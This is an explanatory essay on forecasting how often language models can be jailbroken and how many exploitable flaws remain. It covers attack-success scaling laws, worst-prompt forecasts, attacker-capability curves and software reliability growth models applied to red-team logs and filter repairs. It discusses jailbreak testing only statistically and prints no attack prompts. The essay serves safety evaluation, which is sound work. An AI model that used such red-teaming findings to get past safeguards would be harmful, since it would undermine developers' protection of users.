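Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law is wrong. In this model each request has a barrier E, and its average chance per attempt is e^(−E). The barriers approximately follow a normal distribution across requests, which makes the chances log-normal, and

1 − ASR@N ≈ the average of exp(−N × e^(−E)) over all requests

A log-normal distribution has fewer requests with an extremely small chance of being broken on each attempt than a beta distribution does. The share of requests still unbroken therefore falls ever more steeply on a log-log plot, and the exponent that Feng and colleagues treat as fixed keeps rising. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, Biroli measured an exponent of 0.33 at 30 attempts, 0.49 at 100 and 0.89 at 3,000.

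Biroli fitted both laws to data from up to 100 attempts at each of 400 requests, then compared their forecasts with a separate run of 10,000 attempts per request. Across two Qwen models and three ways of judging the answers, the log-normal forecasts of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of 1.04 to 1.23, while the beta forecasts were off by a factor of 1.25 to 1.94.

Biroli's fit extrapolated a hundredfold from 100 attempts, but it used more data than the run it was predicting. Each attempt was a different variant of the request, and the fit used 300 responses to each variant, or 30,000 responses per request, compared with 10,000 in the run. The test is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that a tester can save money this way.

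Biroli treats requests that never broke as censored instead of dropping them. For Llama 3.1 8B, analysing only the 80 of 100 requests with enough successes would raise the estimated typical chance of success per attempt from about 6% to about 13%.

The choice of judge also strongly affects how many requests seem unbreakable. After 10,000 attempts on the smaller Qwen model, a lenient judge had recorded a break on all 400 requests and a stricter one on all but five. Counting only answers that both judges flagged left 39 requests unbroken. Biroli checked a sample of answers by hand and estimated that 14% of the lenient judge's flags were genuine, compared with 79% of the stricter judge's.

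A third proposal comes from Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, who found that the decline can change from a power law to something much faster:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

Which regime applies depends on the most resistant requests. If some requests can be arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and the power law continues. If even the hardest request has some minimum chance of breaking, every request eventually breaks and the exponential term dominates. Sampling without an attack produced the power law, while a strong attack on a weak model such as Llama 3.2 3B produced the exponential decline. A stronger GPT model stayed close to the power law even under attack.

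Biroli suspects that the exponential part comes from the size of the benchmark. Any finite set of requests has a hardest member. Once the others have broken, the curve describes only that request, and it is exponential because the request has the same chance of breaking on each attempt. When Biroli recalculated the results for smaller random subsets of requests, the exponential decline began earlier, as expected under this explanation. There may still be a real minimum chance of breaking in the wider population of requests, but a curve from a few hundred requests can't establish one.

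False alarms would have the same effect. If a judge wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless answers, no request can appear to succeed less than 0.3% of the time, and the curve becomes exponential after a few hundred attempts. Biroli found something close to this on the smaller Qwen model's 20 hardest requests, where only two of 97 answers flagged by the lenient judge alone were harmful.

The practical trouble is that all these laws can fit the same small test. Below, each curve's settings are chosen so that about 80% of requests survive 10 attempts and 40% survive 100:

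| Share unbroken after | 10 attempts | 30 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 80% | 61% | 40% | 15% | 5% |
| Log-normal | 80% | 63% | 40% | 8% | 0.4% |
| Beta, but one request in five never breaks | 80% | 61% | 40% | 23% | 20% |
| Beta, plus a minimum chance of 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 62% | 40% | 7% | 0.0004% |

Up to 100 attempts, the curves differ by at most two percentage points. Sampling error alone is about four points with 159 requests, the number in Feng and colleagues' test. At 10,000 attempts, the forecasts range from one request in five to fewer than one in 200,000.

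The laws give different forecasts because the first 100 attempts mainly measure requests with a chance of 1% or more, while the result at 10,000 depends on requests with a chance near 0.01%. In the first 100 attempts, those harder requests look the same as unbreakable ones. Counting the successes on each request, as Feng and colleagues do, adds information about easy and moderately hard requests but very little about those with no successes. A forecast to ten times as many attempts as were tested, such as from 100 to 1,000, can still be useful. At a hundred times as many, the choice of law matters more than the data, so a tester should report the answer under several laws.

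### The most dangerous prompt

ASR@N at large N depends on the hardest requests. A developer worried about a single serious failure among millions of users cares instead about the few prompts most likely to get a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict from a much smaller test how dangerous the worst prompt in a large deployment will be.

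For each test prompt they measure the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, even if p is tiny and the behaviour never actually appears. They convert it into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, says that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is a straight line:

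log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b

They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

For example, suppose we estimate from a test of 1,000 prompts that the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent falls from 6 to 4, so it is multiplied by two-thirds. If the trend is a straight line, the exponent is multiplied by two-thirds again with every tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60, even though the test itself produced no harmful answers.

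Jones and colleagues ran their main test on requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a method that fitted a log-normal-type curve to all the prompts were too low 72% of the time. A curve that describes typical prompts well can be badly wrong about extreme ones, so the tail evidently needs its own fit.

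The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large. Part of this error is unavoidable, because the worst of 90,000 random prompts depends partly on luck. But ten points are also few for a line that has to extend across two or three powers of ten.

These experiments mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but isn't the same as a jailbreak. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. In that experiment, the method's predictions of when the worst prompt's chance would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

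Jones and colleagues acknowledge two limitations in their study. They drew the test prompts and the simulated deployment prompts from the same source, and their simulated attackers never adapted to the model's answers. For ordinary users, last month's prompts may be a fair guide to next month's. But an attacker who changes approach after each refusal is sending prompts from a different distribution by the second attempt.

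### How strong is the attacker?

Frailty models treat skill as unobserved, but a tester can sometimes measure it. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) did this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* by using language models as attackers. They removed the attackers' refusal training and paired them with 29 targets in more than 600 combinations. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts on each of 50 harmful requests, using up to four automated methods, and the researchers kept the best result.

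They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Averaged over all targets, an attacker's success rate rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two scores:

log(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = k × gap + b

where the gap is the difference between the attacker's and the target's scores after the same log-odds transformation. The median curve had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. It implies the following success rates:

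| Attacker's exam score | Target's exam score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 71% |
| 60% | 60% | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | 8% |

The same attacker therefore does about four times worse against the stronger of the two targets. A curve fitted to Qwen models also came close to the results for much more capable commercial models that were not used in the fit. This matters for first-break records because a result recorded only as "no break in 25 attempts" may reflect a weak attacker more than a strong target. Recording the attacker's score would let analysts treat part of the hidden frailty as an ordinary covariate.

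As targets, four early Llama models resisted attack far better than their exam scores predicted, probably because of their safety training, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the fit for target strength. The exam score serves as a proxy for safety effort, which developers rarely disclose. Companies that train stronger models have also tended to protect them better, so we can't tell from the curve how much of the resistance comes from capability.

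Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human red-teaming will become less effective as models overtake people. They represent the human by an assumed exam score of 89.8%. On the median curve, this attacker would succeed on about 49% of requests against a target that scores 85%, and on 11% against one that scores 95%. I would not rely on these numbers, because an exam score leaves out much of what an experienced red-teamer knows. FAR.AI's expert far outdid the random search with the same toolkit, and differed only in knowing how to use it. Panfilov and colleagues also note that people carry a trick that worked on one request over to the next.

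## How do reliability growth models estimate the number of flaws left?

First-break times depend only on the sum of the flaws' hit rates, so they can't show how many flaws there are. Suppose one language model has ten flaws that an expert hits on average once every 100 hours each, and another has 100 flaws that the expert hits once every 1,000 hours each. Both have a total hit rate, or hazard, of 0.1 per hour, so both last ten hours on average before the first break. A developer could measure this rate precisely by hiring a thousand experts to attack each model, but still couldn't tell which model had more flaws.

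Statisticians call this an *identification problem* because different values of the unknown quantity produce the same data. Repairing each flaw as soon as someone finds it makes the two models distinguishable. Five repairs cut the first model's hazard from 0.1 to 0.05 per hour, but cut the second's only to 0.095. The next break then takes 20 hours on average for the first model and 10.5 for the second. Reliability growth models estimate the number of flaws from how much repairs lengthen the time between breaks.

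### Four ways for the hazard to fall

*Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth* (Miller, 1985) treats the best-known growth models as variations on one idea. Each flaw has its own constant hit rate, flaws cause failures independently of one another, and engineers remove each flaw the first time it causes a failure. *Large Sample Theory for Statistical Inference in Several Software Reliability Models* (Geurts, Hasselaar and Verhagen) lists the further assumptions that testers notice every failure, repairs introduce no new faults, and the test inputs are a random sample of what users will send.

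The oldest of the four models, which Jelinski and Moranda published in 1972, assumes that there are N flaws and that all of them are equally easy to hit. If φ is the hit rate of a single flaw, the hazard before the i-th break is

h_i = φ(N − i + 1)

because i − 1 flaws have already gone. Every repair lowers the hazard by the same amount, φ, and the last one brings it to zero.

Goel and Okumoto's model of 1980 makes the number of flaws random, with an average of a. Testers find each flaw at rate b, so the expected number found by time t, m(t), grows in proportion to what is left:

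dm/dt = b(a − m), which gives m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

The expected number remaining is a·e^(−bt). The model's hazard falls smoothly with testing time, regardless of how many flaws the testers have found. It never reaches zero, supposedly because some repairs fail. Geurts and colleagues call the hazard's exponential shape "completely arbitrary" and suggest treating the model as an easier approximation to Jelinski–Moranda.

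In the Musa–Okumoto model, each flaw found lowers the hazard by the same *percentage*. With a starting hazard of λ₀ and a constant θ that sets the percentage,

dm/dt = λ₀e^(−θm), which gives m(t) = ln(1 + λ₀θt) / θ

A logarithm grows without limit, so this model has no finite total number of flaws. A developer can use it to estimate how many flaws the next 1,000 hours will reveal, but not how many are left.

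Littlewood (1981), in *Stochastic Reliability-Growth*, objected to the assumption that all faults contribute equally to the failure rate. If they don't, testers tend to find the biggest contributors first, and early repairs help more than later ones. Littlewood's model draws each flaw's hit rate from a gamma distribution with average α/β. A flaw that has stayed hidden for t hours is probably a hard one, so the average rate among hidden flaws falls to α/(β + t). The hazard is then

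h(t) = (N − number found so far) × α / (β + t)

This is frailty again, with flaws in place of attackers. The hazard drops at each repair and also drifts down between repairs.

Whether a reliability growth model treats all flaws as equally easy to find can greatly change its estimate. Suppose an AI model has two easy flaws, which experts hit at a rate of 0.04 per hour each, and 20 hard ones, at 0.001 each. Its hazard starts at 0.10 per hour. If the testers find the two easy flaws first, the hazard drops to 0.06 and then to 0.02. These are equal steps of 0.04, as Jelinski–Moranda assumes. Extending the line to zero gives a total of 2.5 flaws, with half a flaw left, when 20 actually remain.

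Flaws in real software seem to have very different hit rates, whereas Jelinski and Moranda's model assumes the rates are equal. Miller cites experiments in which Nagel debugged the same programs repeatedly and found that each flaw's hit rate was very roughly a constant fraction of the previous flaw's. Work at IBM found an inverse power law instead, but the rates were also very unequal.

### Six flaws, worked through

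Suppose a red team finds six flaws in a language model, and each flaw is repaired before the team searches for the next. The six searches take 10, 12, 15, 19, 24 and 32 hours of work.

Under Jelinski–Moranda, an interval of t_i hours contributes h_i × exp(−h_i t_i) to the likelihood. Multiplying the six contributions together and choosing the φ that makes the result largest for a given N leads to

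φ = 6 / (112N − 355)

The 112 is the total number of hours. The 355 comes from multiplying each interval by the number of repairs before it: 0×10 + 1×12 + 2×15 + 3×19 + 4×24 + 5×32. Putting this φ back into the likelihood and maximising over N gives

1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − 5) = 6 / (N − 355/112)

At N = 7, the left side is 1.593 and the right side is 1.566. At N = 8, they are 1.218 and 1.242. The two sides are equal at N of about 7.3, so the estimate is 7.3 flaws in total, of which 1.3 remain. With φ at 0.0129 per hour, the next break should take about 58 hours on average.

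The fit is almost too good. The estimated model predicts average intervals of 10.6, 12.3, 14.6, 17.9, 23.3 and 33.3 hours, all within about an hour and a half of the invented data. Yet other totals explain the same data nearly as well. The last column compares the likelihood of each total with that of the best whole number, seven:

| Total flaws | Flaws left | Average hours to next break | Relative likelihood |
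|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | Never | 0.88 |
| 7 | 1 | 72 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 2 | 45 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 4 | 32 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 14 | 22 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 94 | 19 | 0.65 |
| No limit | No limit | 19 | 0.63 |

The usual way to turn such likelihoods into a confidence interval is the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the difference in log-likelihood. For 7.3 flaws against an infinite number,

2 × (−23.09 + 23.56) ≈ 0.9

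A 95% interval includes every total whose statistic is below 3.84, so it runs from six flaws, which would mean none remain, to infinity. The 3.84 cut-off is an approximation for large samples. *Confidence Intervals for N in the Exponential Order Statistics Problem*, by Finkelstein, Tucker and Veeh, provides a method that works for samples of any size, but it also gives no upper limit on the total when applied to these six flaws.

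The estimate also depends heavily on the last interval. If the sixth flaw had taken 24 hours instead of 32, the total time would be 104 hours and the weighted sum 315, and the estimated total would rise to about 8.4 flaws, leaving 2.4 instead of 1.3. With a last interval of 62 hours or more, the estimated total is exactly six, which leaves none. With 2 hours or less, there is no finite estimate. Finkelstein and colleagues show that this happens whenever the break times, counted from the start of testing, add up to at least T(n + 1)/2, where T is the total testing time and n the number of breaks. For the original six flaws they add up to 317, below the limit of 392, so the estimate is finite.

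Time without a jailbreak can change the estimate just as drastically. If the team worked for 18 more hours after the sixth repair without finding another jailbreak, the estimated total would fall to six and the developer could announce that no flaws remained, even though the expected wait for the next one under the fitted model was 58 hours.

The intervals got longer five times in a row, which is good evidence of improvement, because six intervals in random order would come out like that only once in 720 times. The Jelinski–Moranda model doesn't use this ordering, though, because its likelihood depends only on the number of breaks, the total time and the sum of the break times. Even strong evidence that the hazard is falling wouldn't show that it is falling towards zero.

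### The same six flaws under other models

Fitting the Goel–Okumoto model takes two equations. The expected number found must equal six, and with x = 112b,

1/x − 1/(e^x − 1) = 317 / (6 × 112) = 0.472

which gives x = 0.34, b = 0.0030 and a = 20.8. By this estimate the red team has found only 29% of the flaws, and 14.8 remain.

In the best Musa–Okumoto fit, each flaw found lowers the hazard by about 6%. Littlewood's model has three unknowns, which is a lot to estimate from six flaws. When the variation in hit rates is estimated from the data, the best fit has no variation, which reduces the model to Jelinski–Moranda. Fixing α at 1 instead, which makes a few flaws fairly easy to find and most of them hard, gives an estimated total of about 16 flaws.

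| Growth model | Total flaws | Left now | New flaws expected in next 112 hours | In next 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda | 7.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Littlewood, α = 1 | 16 | 10 | 2.7 | 9.7 |
| Goel–Okumoto | 20.8 | 14.8 | 4.3 | 14.8 |
| Musa–Okumoto | No finite total | No finite total | 4.3 | 53 |

The data are at most 1.6 times as probable under one of these fits as under another, which is very weak evidence for choosing between them. The Goel–Okumoto and Musa–Okumoto predictions match for the next 112 hours but differ more than threefold for the next 10,000.

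The gap between the first and third rows is especially awkward because, as Miller shows, a single run of testing can't distinguish Jelinski–Moranda from Goel–Okumoto. Given the number of flaws found, the break times have the same distribution under both models. The estimates differ because Jelinski–Moranda also uses the probability of finding exactly six of N flaws. That probability is at most 40% if there are seven flaws and at most 19% if there are 20, which favors small totals. Goel–Okumoto treats the total as random, which removes this preference. The extra 13.5 flaws in its estimate therefore come from an assumption about how flaws get into an AI model, which attack logs don't record.

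### Would more breaks settle it?

Six flaws is a small sample, and a larger one helps, but slowly. If the Goel–Okumoto model is correct and the testers have found half of the flaws, they would typically need to have found about 97 before the same test could rule out a constant hazard, which would imply an unlimited number of flaws. If they have found three quarters, 25 would be enough, and if they have found 90%, ten would be. So the estimate becomes trustworthy when the testers have found nearly all the flaws. Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, mention a similar earlier result and note that it has little practical value, since nobody knows when debugging is nearly finished.

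They also tried the Jelinski–Moranda model on failure records from real software projects, where it went wrong in opposite ways. For one system, the estimated number of faults was infinite through the first 150 failures. For another, from the 25th failure onwards, the estimate repeatedly equalled the number of faults already found, which implied that none were left, but the program then failed again. In almost every data set they analysed, the model's predictions were too optimistic.

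An infinite estimate can occur by chance even when all the assumptions are true, and *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model* gives a formula for how often this happens. If a language model had ten flaws that were equally easy to find, the first six breaks would produce an infinite estimate about 30% of the time. With 20 flaws, it would happen about 41% of the time.

Littlewood and Sofer use a graph to show why the number of flaws, N, is hard to estimate. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, the hazard plotted against the number of repairs is a straight line sloping down. The line meets the vertical axis at the starting hazard, close to the data, and the horizontal axis at N, which may be far from the data, so a small error in the slope can change the estimate of N a great deal. In the six-flaw example, going from seven flaws to infinitely many lowers the estimated starting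 hazard only from 0.098 to 0.054 per hour. Littlewood and Sofer therefore estimated the starting hazard instead of N, and averaged over all plausible values rather than picking the single best one. This predicted reliability better than the original method on every data set they tried.

A better estimation method doesn't solve the problem of choosing the wrong growth model. In *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability*, Miller (1988) generated about 50 failures over 100 units of time from a process with a constant rate, then compared them with the true straight line and a Musa–Okumoto curve, which bends. The random scatter in the data was at least as large as the difference between the two, so both would probably have passed a statistical test. Over the next 100 units, the straight line predicts 50 more failures and the curve about 27. *Estimating the number of distinct faults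 in a program* (2018), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code, says most estimates of remaining faults are "nonsense", partly because first-discovery times contain too little information.

A good fit is easy to achieve, which weakens the common advice to pick whichever model fits best. Mičko, Chren and Rossi (2022), in *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*, fitted nine growth models to the defect records of 88 projects. Eight of the nine explained at least 93% of the variation on average, including both models that assume a finite total number of defects and models that don't. They also mention an earlier study of five projects in which the best-fitting model predicted worst.

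One way to learn more about the flaws themselves is to repeat the test from the same starting point, which suits language models unusually well. Nagel's experiments restarted each program from its original, unrepaired state 50 times. Miller notes that with enough such runs, an experimenter can estimate the hit rate of each flaw as precisely as desired. A developer can restore last month's model and filters, give them to a second red team that knows nothing of the first one's results, and repeat the whole sequence of breaks and repairs. Most of the expense is the experts' time. Repeated runs would still reveal little about flaws so hard to find that no team hits them.

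### What counts as one repair?

All four growth models assume that a repair completely removes one flaw and changes nothing else. This is rarely true of repairs to a language model. Pan and colleagues count retraining, policy changes and stricter limits on what a system may do as AI equivalents of fixing a bug, and any of these can change how the model responds to requests unrelated to the original break.

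A Jelinski–Moranda estimate can still be correct when one filter update blocks many attacks, because a flaw is whatever one repair removes. Suppose there are 12 ways into an AI model, each with a hit rate of 0.01 per hour, and every update closes three of them. The hazard falls from 0.12 to 0.09, 0.06, 0.03 and zero, which matches a Jelinski–Moranda model with four flaws that each have a hit rate of 0.03. The forecast goes wrong if the developer changes the method of repair halfway. An engineer who blocks individual phrases will find more flaws in the same AI model than one who retrains the filter, so a count from the first month may not apply to the second.

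When safeguards are layered, the same model can appear to have different numbers of flaws depending on which gaps the developer closes. Suppose an attacker has to get past two filters, each with three gaps, and each of the nine combinations of gaps has a hit rate of 0.01. After every break, the developer can close either of the two gaps that the attacker used. Repairing only the first filter takes the hazard from 0.09 to 0.06, 0.03 and zero, so the developer counts three flaws. Alternating between the filters takes it from 0.09 to 0.06, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and zero, so the developer counts five. Ordinary software has interactions too. Miller reports that, in NASA experiments, a program with two bugs could fail at a higher rate than the sum of the bugs' separate failure rates.

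Partial repairs leave some of the hazard in place. If five flaws each have a hit rate of 0.02 per hour and each repair covers 80% of a flaw, the five weakened flaws together still have a hazard of 0.02 per hour, the same as one untouched flaw. Anthropic's new filter for Claude Fable 5 was a much better repair, blocking the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but the remainder may still matter to an attacker who can easily retry. When the next break occurs, someone has to decide whether it came from a new flaw or a partly repaired one before it can be counted in a growth model.

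Retraining may also open new flaws. If each repair introduces r new ones on average, and each of those needs a repair of its own, then N original flaws lead to a total of

N × (1 + r + r² + …) = N / (1 − r)

discoveries, as long as r is below 1. Ten original flaws would become about 14 with r = 0.3, and 100 with r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the developer can expect never to finish. Mičko and colleagues warn that testers are less likely to notice faults introduced by repairs, because they seldom test the repaired code as thoroughly as they tested the original. The same could easily happen with a filter that a developer retrains overnight.

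Growth models also treat every hour of testing as equivalent, but novices improve with practice, as the Chalmers students did. An *S-shaped* growth model allows for this slow start by assuming that the discovery rate first rises and then falls. One version, also credited to Goel and Okumoto, is m(t) = a(1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt)). It could suit a team of beginners, but not experts who start with a list of known tricks, because they find flaws fastest at the start.

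A cautious developer can avoid all these assumptions about repairs by treating each repaired version as a new system, an option Miller discusses for software that must almost never fail. This is safe, but it discards everything learned about the old version, which growth models use to estimate the number of flaws left.

### A failure rate that never reaches zero

Jelinski–Moranda, Goel–Okumoto and Littlewood's model all imply that testing for long enough will eventually remove nearly every flaw. Hong and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI, because an algorithm may have intrinsic errors that nobody can remove. They describe a proposal by Bastani and Chen (1990) to add together two independent streams of failures, one with a falling rate and one with a constant rate. Using Goel–Okumoto for the falling part, the hazard would be

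h(t) = ab·e^(−bt) + c

where c is the rate that no repair can reduce. This seems plausible for language models, which choose their words partly at random. A request that a model refuses 9,999 times might succeed on the next attempt without pointing to any particular thing to fix.

The constant part of the hazard, c, is hard to detect until most of the repairable flaws are gone. With a = 20, b = 0.01 and c = 0.005 per hour, c accounts for about 2% of the hazard at the start. After 500 hours, the testers can expect to have recorded about 22 breaks, of which only two or three came from the constant part. About 0.13 repairable flaws remain, but the testers should still expect about five breaks over the next 1,000 hours, nearly all of them from the part that repairs don't affect. A developer who left c out of the calculation and attributed the slowdown to the removal of flaws would seriously underestimate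 the number of breaks to come.

### AI systems and penetration tests

Driverless cars have supplied some of the best public data for growth models of AI. Hong and colleagues describe an analysis of how often test cars in California left autonomous mode, adjusted for miles driven. The estimated rate fell over two years for Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI, and stayed flat for Zoox. Pan and colleagues fitted a simpler model to monthly counts of the same events, allowing for more variation than independent events would show. Waymo's rate fell by an estimated 2% a month, but the standard error was 1.6 percentage points, so the fall could have been chance. Cruise and Pony AI still showed improvement. Jailbreak counts probably vary even more from month to month, because one published technique can lead to many breaks.

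Neither analysis estimates how many faults the cars have left. A driver may take over because of an unusual junction, bad weather or simple caution, and it isn't obvious that the list of such causes is finite.

Experiments on image classifiers are closer to jailbreaking because they involve deliberate attacks. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Faddi and colleagues (2024), who attacked classifiers with images altered to cause mistakes. They recorded when each attack succeeded, the number of mistakes in each run, and the percentage of attacks that came from each of two attack algorithms. An analyst can use these percentages to adjust the failure rate for the mix of attacks. A red team could make the same adjustment using the share of its hours spent on each kind of jailbreak. To estimate how many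 flaws are left, it would also need to know which breaks shared a cause and what the developer repaired between them.

Nagaraju, Fiondella and Wandji have applied growth models to security testing. Their paper, *An Open-Source Tool to Support the Quantitative Assessment of Cyber Security*, presents a program that uses data from penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break into a system, to estimate how many vulnerabilities remain. They want software buyers to put numerical security requirements into contracts, so that contractors can check their progress and report early if they are likely to miss the target.

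Regular measurement of this kind would improve on a contract that merely asks for secure software, and a developer could use the same approach for jailbreaks. But if the contract allowed at most five remaining flaws, the six-flaw log would pass under Jelinski–Moranda, which estimates 1.3 remaining, and fail under Goel–Okumoto, which estimates 14.8. The contract would have to name the growth model as well as the limit, and each side would know in advance which model it preferred. A limit on the number of new flaws found in the next 100 hours of testing would be easier to enforce, because the buyer could pay for the testing and count the flaws it found.

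## Do the forecasts hold when attack effort changes?

Every growth model needs a measure of time. The six-flaw log counted hours of work, but many real logs record only dates, which are misleading when the amount of attacking changes. Suppose a red team starts with ten full-time testers and halves its staff every week. Suppose also that the language model has so many flaws that repairs make no noticeable difference, and that the testers find one new flaw for every ten hours they work.

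| Week | Hours of attack | New flaws | New flaws per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 50 | 5 | 10 |

The Goel–Okumoto model fits these counts perfectly when time is measured in weeks. It estimates that there were 80 flaws in total and that five remain, and it forecasts two or three discoveries in week 5. But if the developer brings all ten testers back that week, they will find 40.

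If the staff kept halving, the team would work 800 hours in all, and at one flaw per ten hours it would find 80 flaws. The growth model's figure of 80 is therefore an estimate of how many flaws the testers will find before they all leave, and it does not measure how many flaws there are.

Rising effort causes the opposite error. Suppose another language model has 100 flaws, each of which takes a tester 1,000 hours to find on average. A team that works about 220 hours in the first month, 290 in the second, 410 in the third and 690 in the fourth can expect to find about 20 flaws each month. The steady count makes it look as if the flaws are not running out, though only about 20 are left after the fourth month.

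### Correcting for effort

The simplest correction is to replace the date with W(t), the total effort that attackers have spent by date t:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bW(t)))

In the first example, discoveries plotted against hours form a straight line, so the estimated total becomes infinite. That is the right answer because the counts show no sign that flaws are running out. To use this correction, a developer needs to know how many hours each attacker spent, including those who found nothing. An hour must also represent about the same amount of effort throughout.

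When nobody kept timesheets, an analyst can assume a shape for the effort curve, called an *effort function*. One possibility is

W(t) = W_max × (1 − e^(−ct))

where W_max is all the effort that attackers will ever spend. Discoveries then level off at a(1 − e^(−bW_max)), which is below the true total a, because the attackers stop before the flaws run out. But the analyst needs some independent evidence about effort, such as the number of active accounts. If the only data are the discoveries, a fixed team running out of flaws and a shrinking team with plenty left can produce identical counts.

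Covariates can correct for differences in who did the testing. For example, a Cox regression could include the share of hours that experts worked. Daughtrey (2017), in *Securing Systems through Software Reliability Engineering*, suggests recording the knowledge, skills and resources behind each security test, and how motivated an attacker would have to be to persist until they got the same result. Motivation seems the hardest of these to record for paid testers. The covariate also has to vary separately from the repairs. If experts do all the testing in January and novices do it all in February, a regression can't determine whether a drop in discoveries came from the repairs or from the switch to novices.

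A *change point* is a date after which the hazard per hour takes a new value, perhaps because someone published a new technique. Estimating the size of the change requires many breaks both before and after that date. Suppose testers find ten flaws in the 500 hours before the date and ten in the 250 hours after it. The hazard seems to have doubled, but a 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.8 to 4.8. An analyst who picks the date by looking for a jump in the data will also find jumps that are due only to chance.

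These corrections help explain past breaks, but a forecast still depends on a guess about future attack effort, and finding one change point does not help predict when the next will occur.

### Scoring a forecast one step ahead

A growth model can fit old data well and still predict badly, so a fair test uses data that played no part in the fit. In *one-step-ahead* scoring, the analyst fits the model to the first few intervals between flaws, predicts the next interval, waits to see how long it is, adds it to the data and repeats. Each prediction is a whole probability distribution, F, and its score is

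u = F(actual interval)

Each forecast's score is the predicted chance of an interval no longer than the one that occurred. If the forecasts are good, the scores should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Scores cluster near 1 when the real intervals are consistently longer than predicted, and near 0 when they are consistently shorter.

On the six-flaw log, a constant-hazard model, which predicts each search from the average of those before it, does this:

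| Search | Predicted average (hours) | Actual (hours) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 11 | 15 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 12.3 | 19 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 14 | 24 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 16 | 32 | 0.86 |

All five scores are above one half, which would happen only about one time in 20 if the hazard were constant. This is some evidence against the constant-hazard model, which the earlier likelihood comparison did not rule out.

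Another test compares two models directly by how probable the observed search time is under each. Jelinski–Moranda, fitted to the first five searches, predicts an average of 38 hours for the sixth. The sixth search actually took 32 hours, which was about 1.3 times as probable under that forecast as under the constant-hazard one. A single ratio of 1.3 is weak evidence, but multiplying the ratios from many forecasts can show which model predicts better.

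Researchers have had such tests for decades but have seldom used them. In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, Littlewood (2025) replies to Derek Jones, who had read many papers on models based on computing time between faults. Jones had found none that compared the predicted time to the next fault with the actual time. He described "a cottage industry" of papers that fit curves to historical data instead.

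A good one-step score is evidence only about the next step, because growth models can give similar near-term forecasts but different total flaw counts, as Goel–Okumoto and Musa–Okumoto did on the six-flaw log.

### Does finding holes use them up?

Security researchers have argued for two decades about whether finding and fixing software vulnerabilities noticeably reduces the number that remain. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla took 1,391 vulnerabilities from a US government index and estimated when each had entered the software.

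Rescorla examined four programs separately, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no significant downward trend in vulnerability discoveries. The Windows data were too irregular for the fitting software to fit an exponential curve. When Rescorla grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the software, discoveries clearly declined for the 1999 group but not for the 1997, 1998 or 2000 groups. The discovery rate could still have been constant, which would imply an effectively unlimited supply of vulnerabilities.

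Fitting a single exponential curve to all the vulnerabilities gave a very different estimate. It put the total at 1,521, which would mean that people had already found 91% of them. Rescorla warned that this fit exaggerates depletion. The data came mainly from 1997 to 2002, so a program released in 2001 could not contribute a three-year-old vulnerability, and old vulnerabilities looked rarer than they were.

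A program can also appear to become more reliable because people lose interest in it as it ages and find fewer vulnerabilities. Rescorla couldn't correct for changes in effort because the only available measure of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was also what he was trying to explain.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, used better data and reached a more hopeful result. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security, and checked old versions of its source code to find when each vulnerability first appeared. Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of which were present at the start of the study. Reports of those 87 fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a larger drop than chance would easily explain.

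They then tried seven growth models. Only Musa's logarithmic model, the same type as Musa–Okumoto, passed both a test of fit and a one-step-ahead test. According to this model, people found the original flaws at a rate of 0.051 a day at the start and 0.024 a day by the end, when they had found 67.6% of them.

That percentage implies about 129 original flaws, with 42 still unreported, but the logarithmic model has no finite total. If its fitted curve continues, the number of reported flaws will pass 129 in roughly six more years. The data support the fall in the reporting rate much better than the estimate of how many flaws remain.

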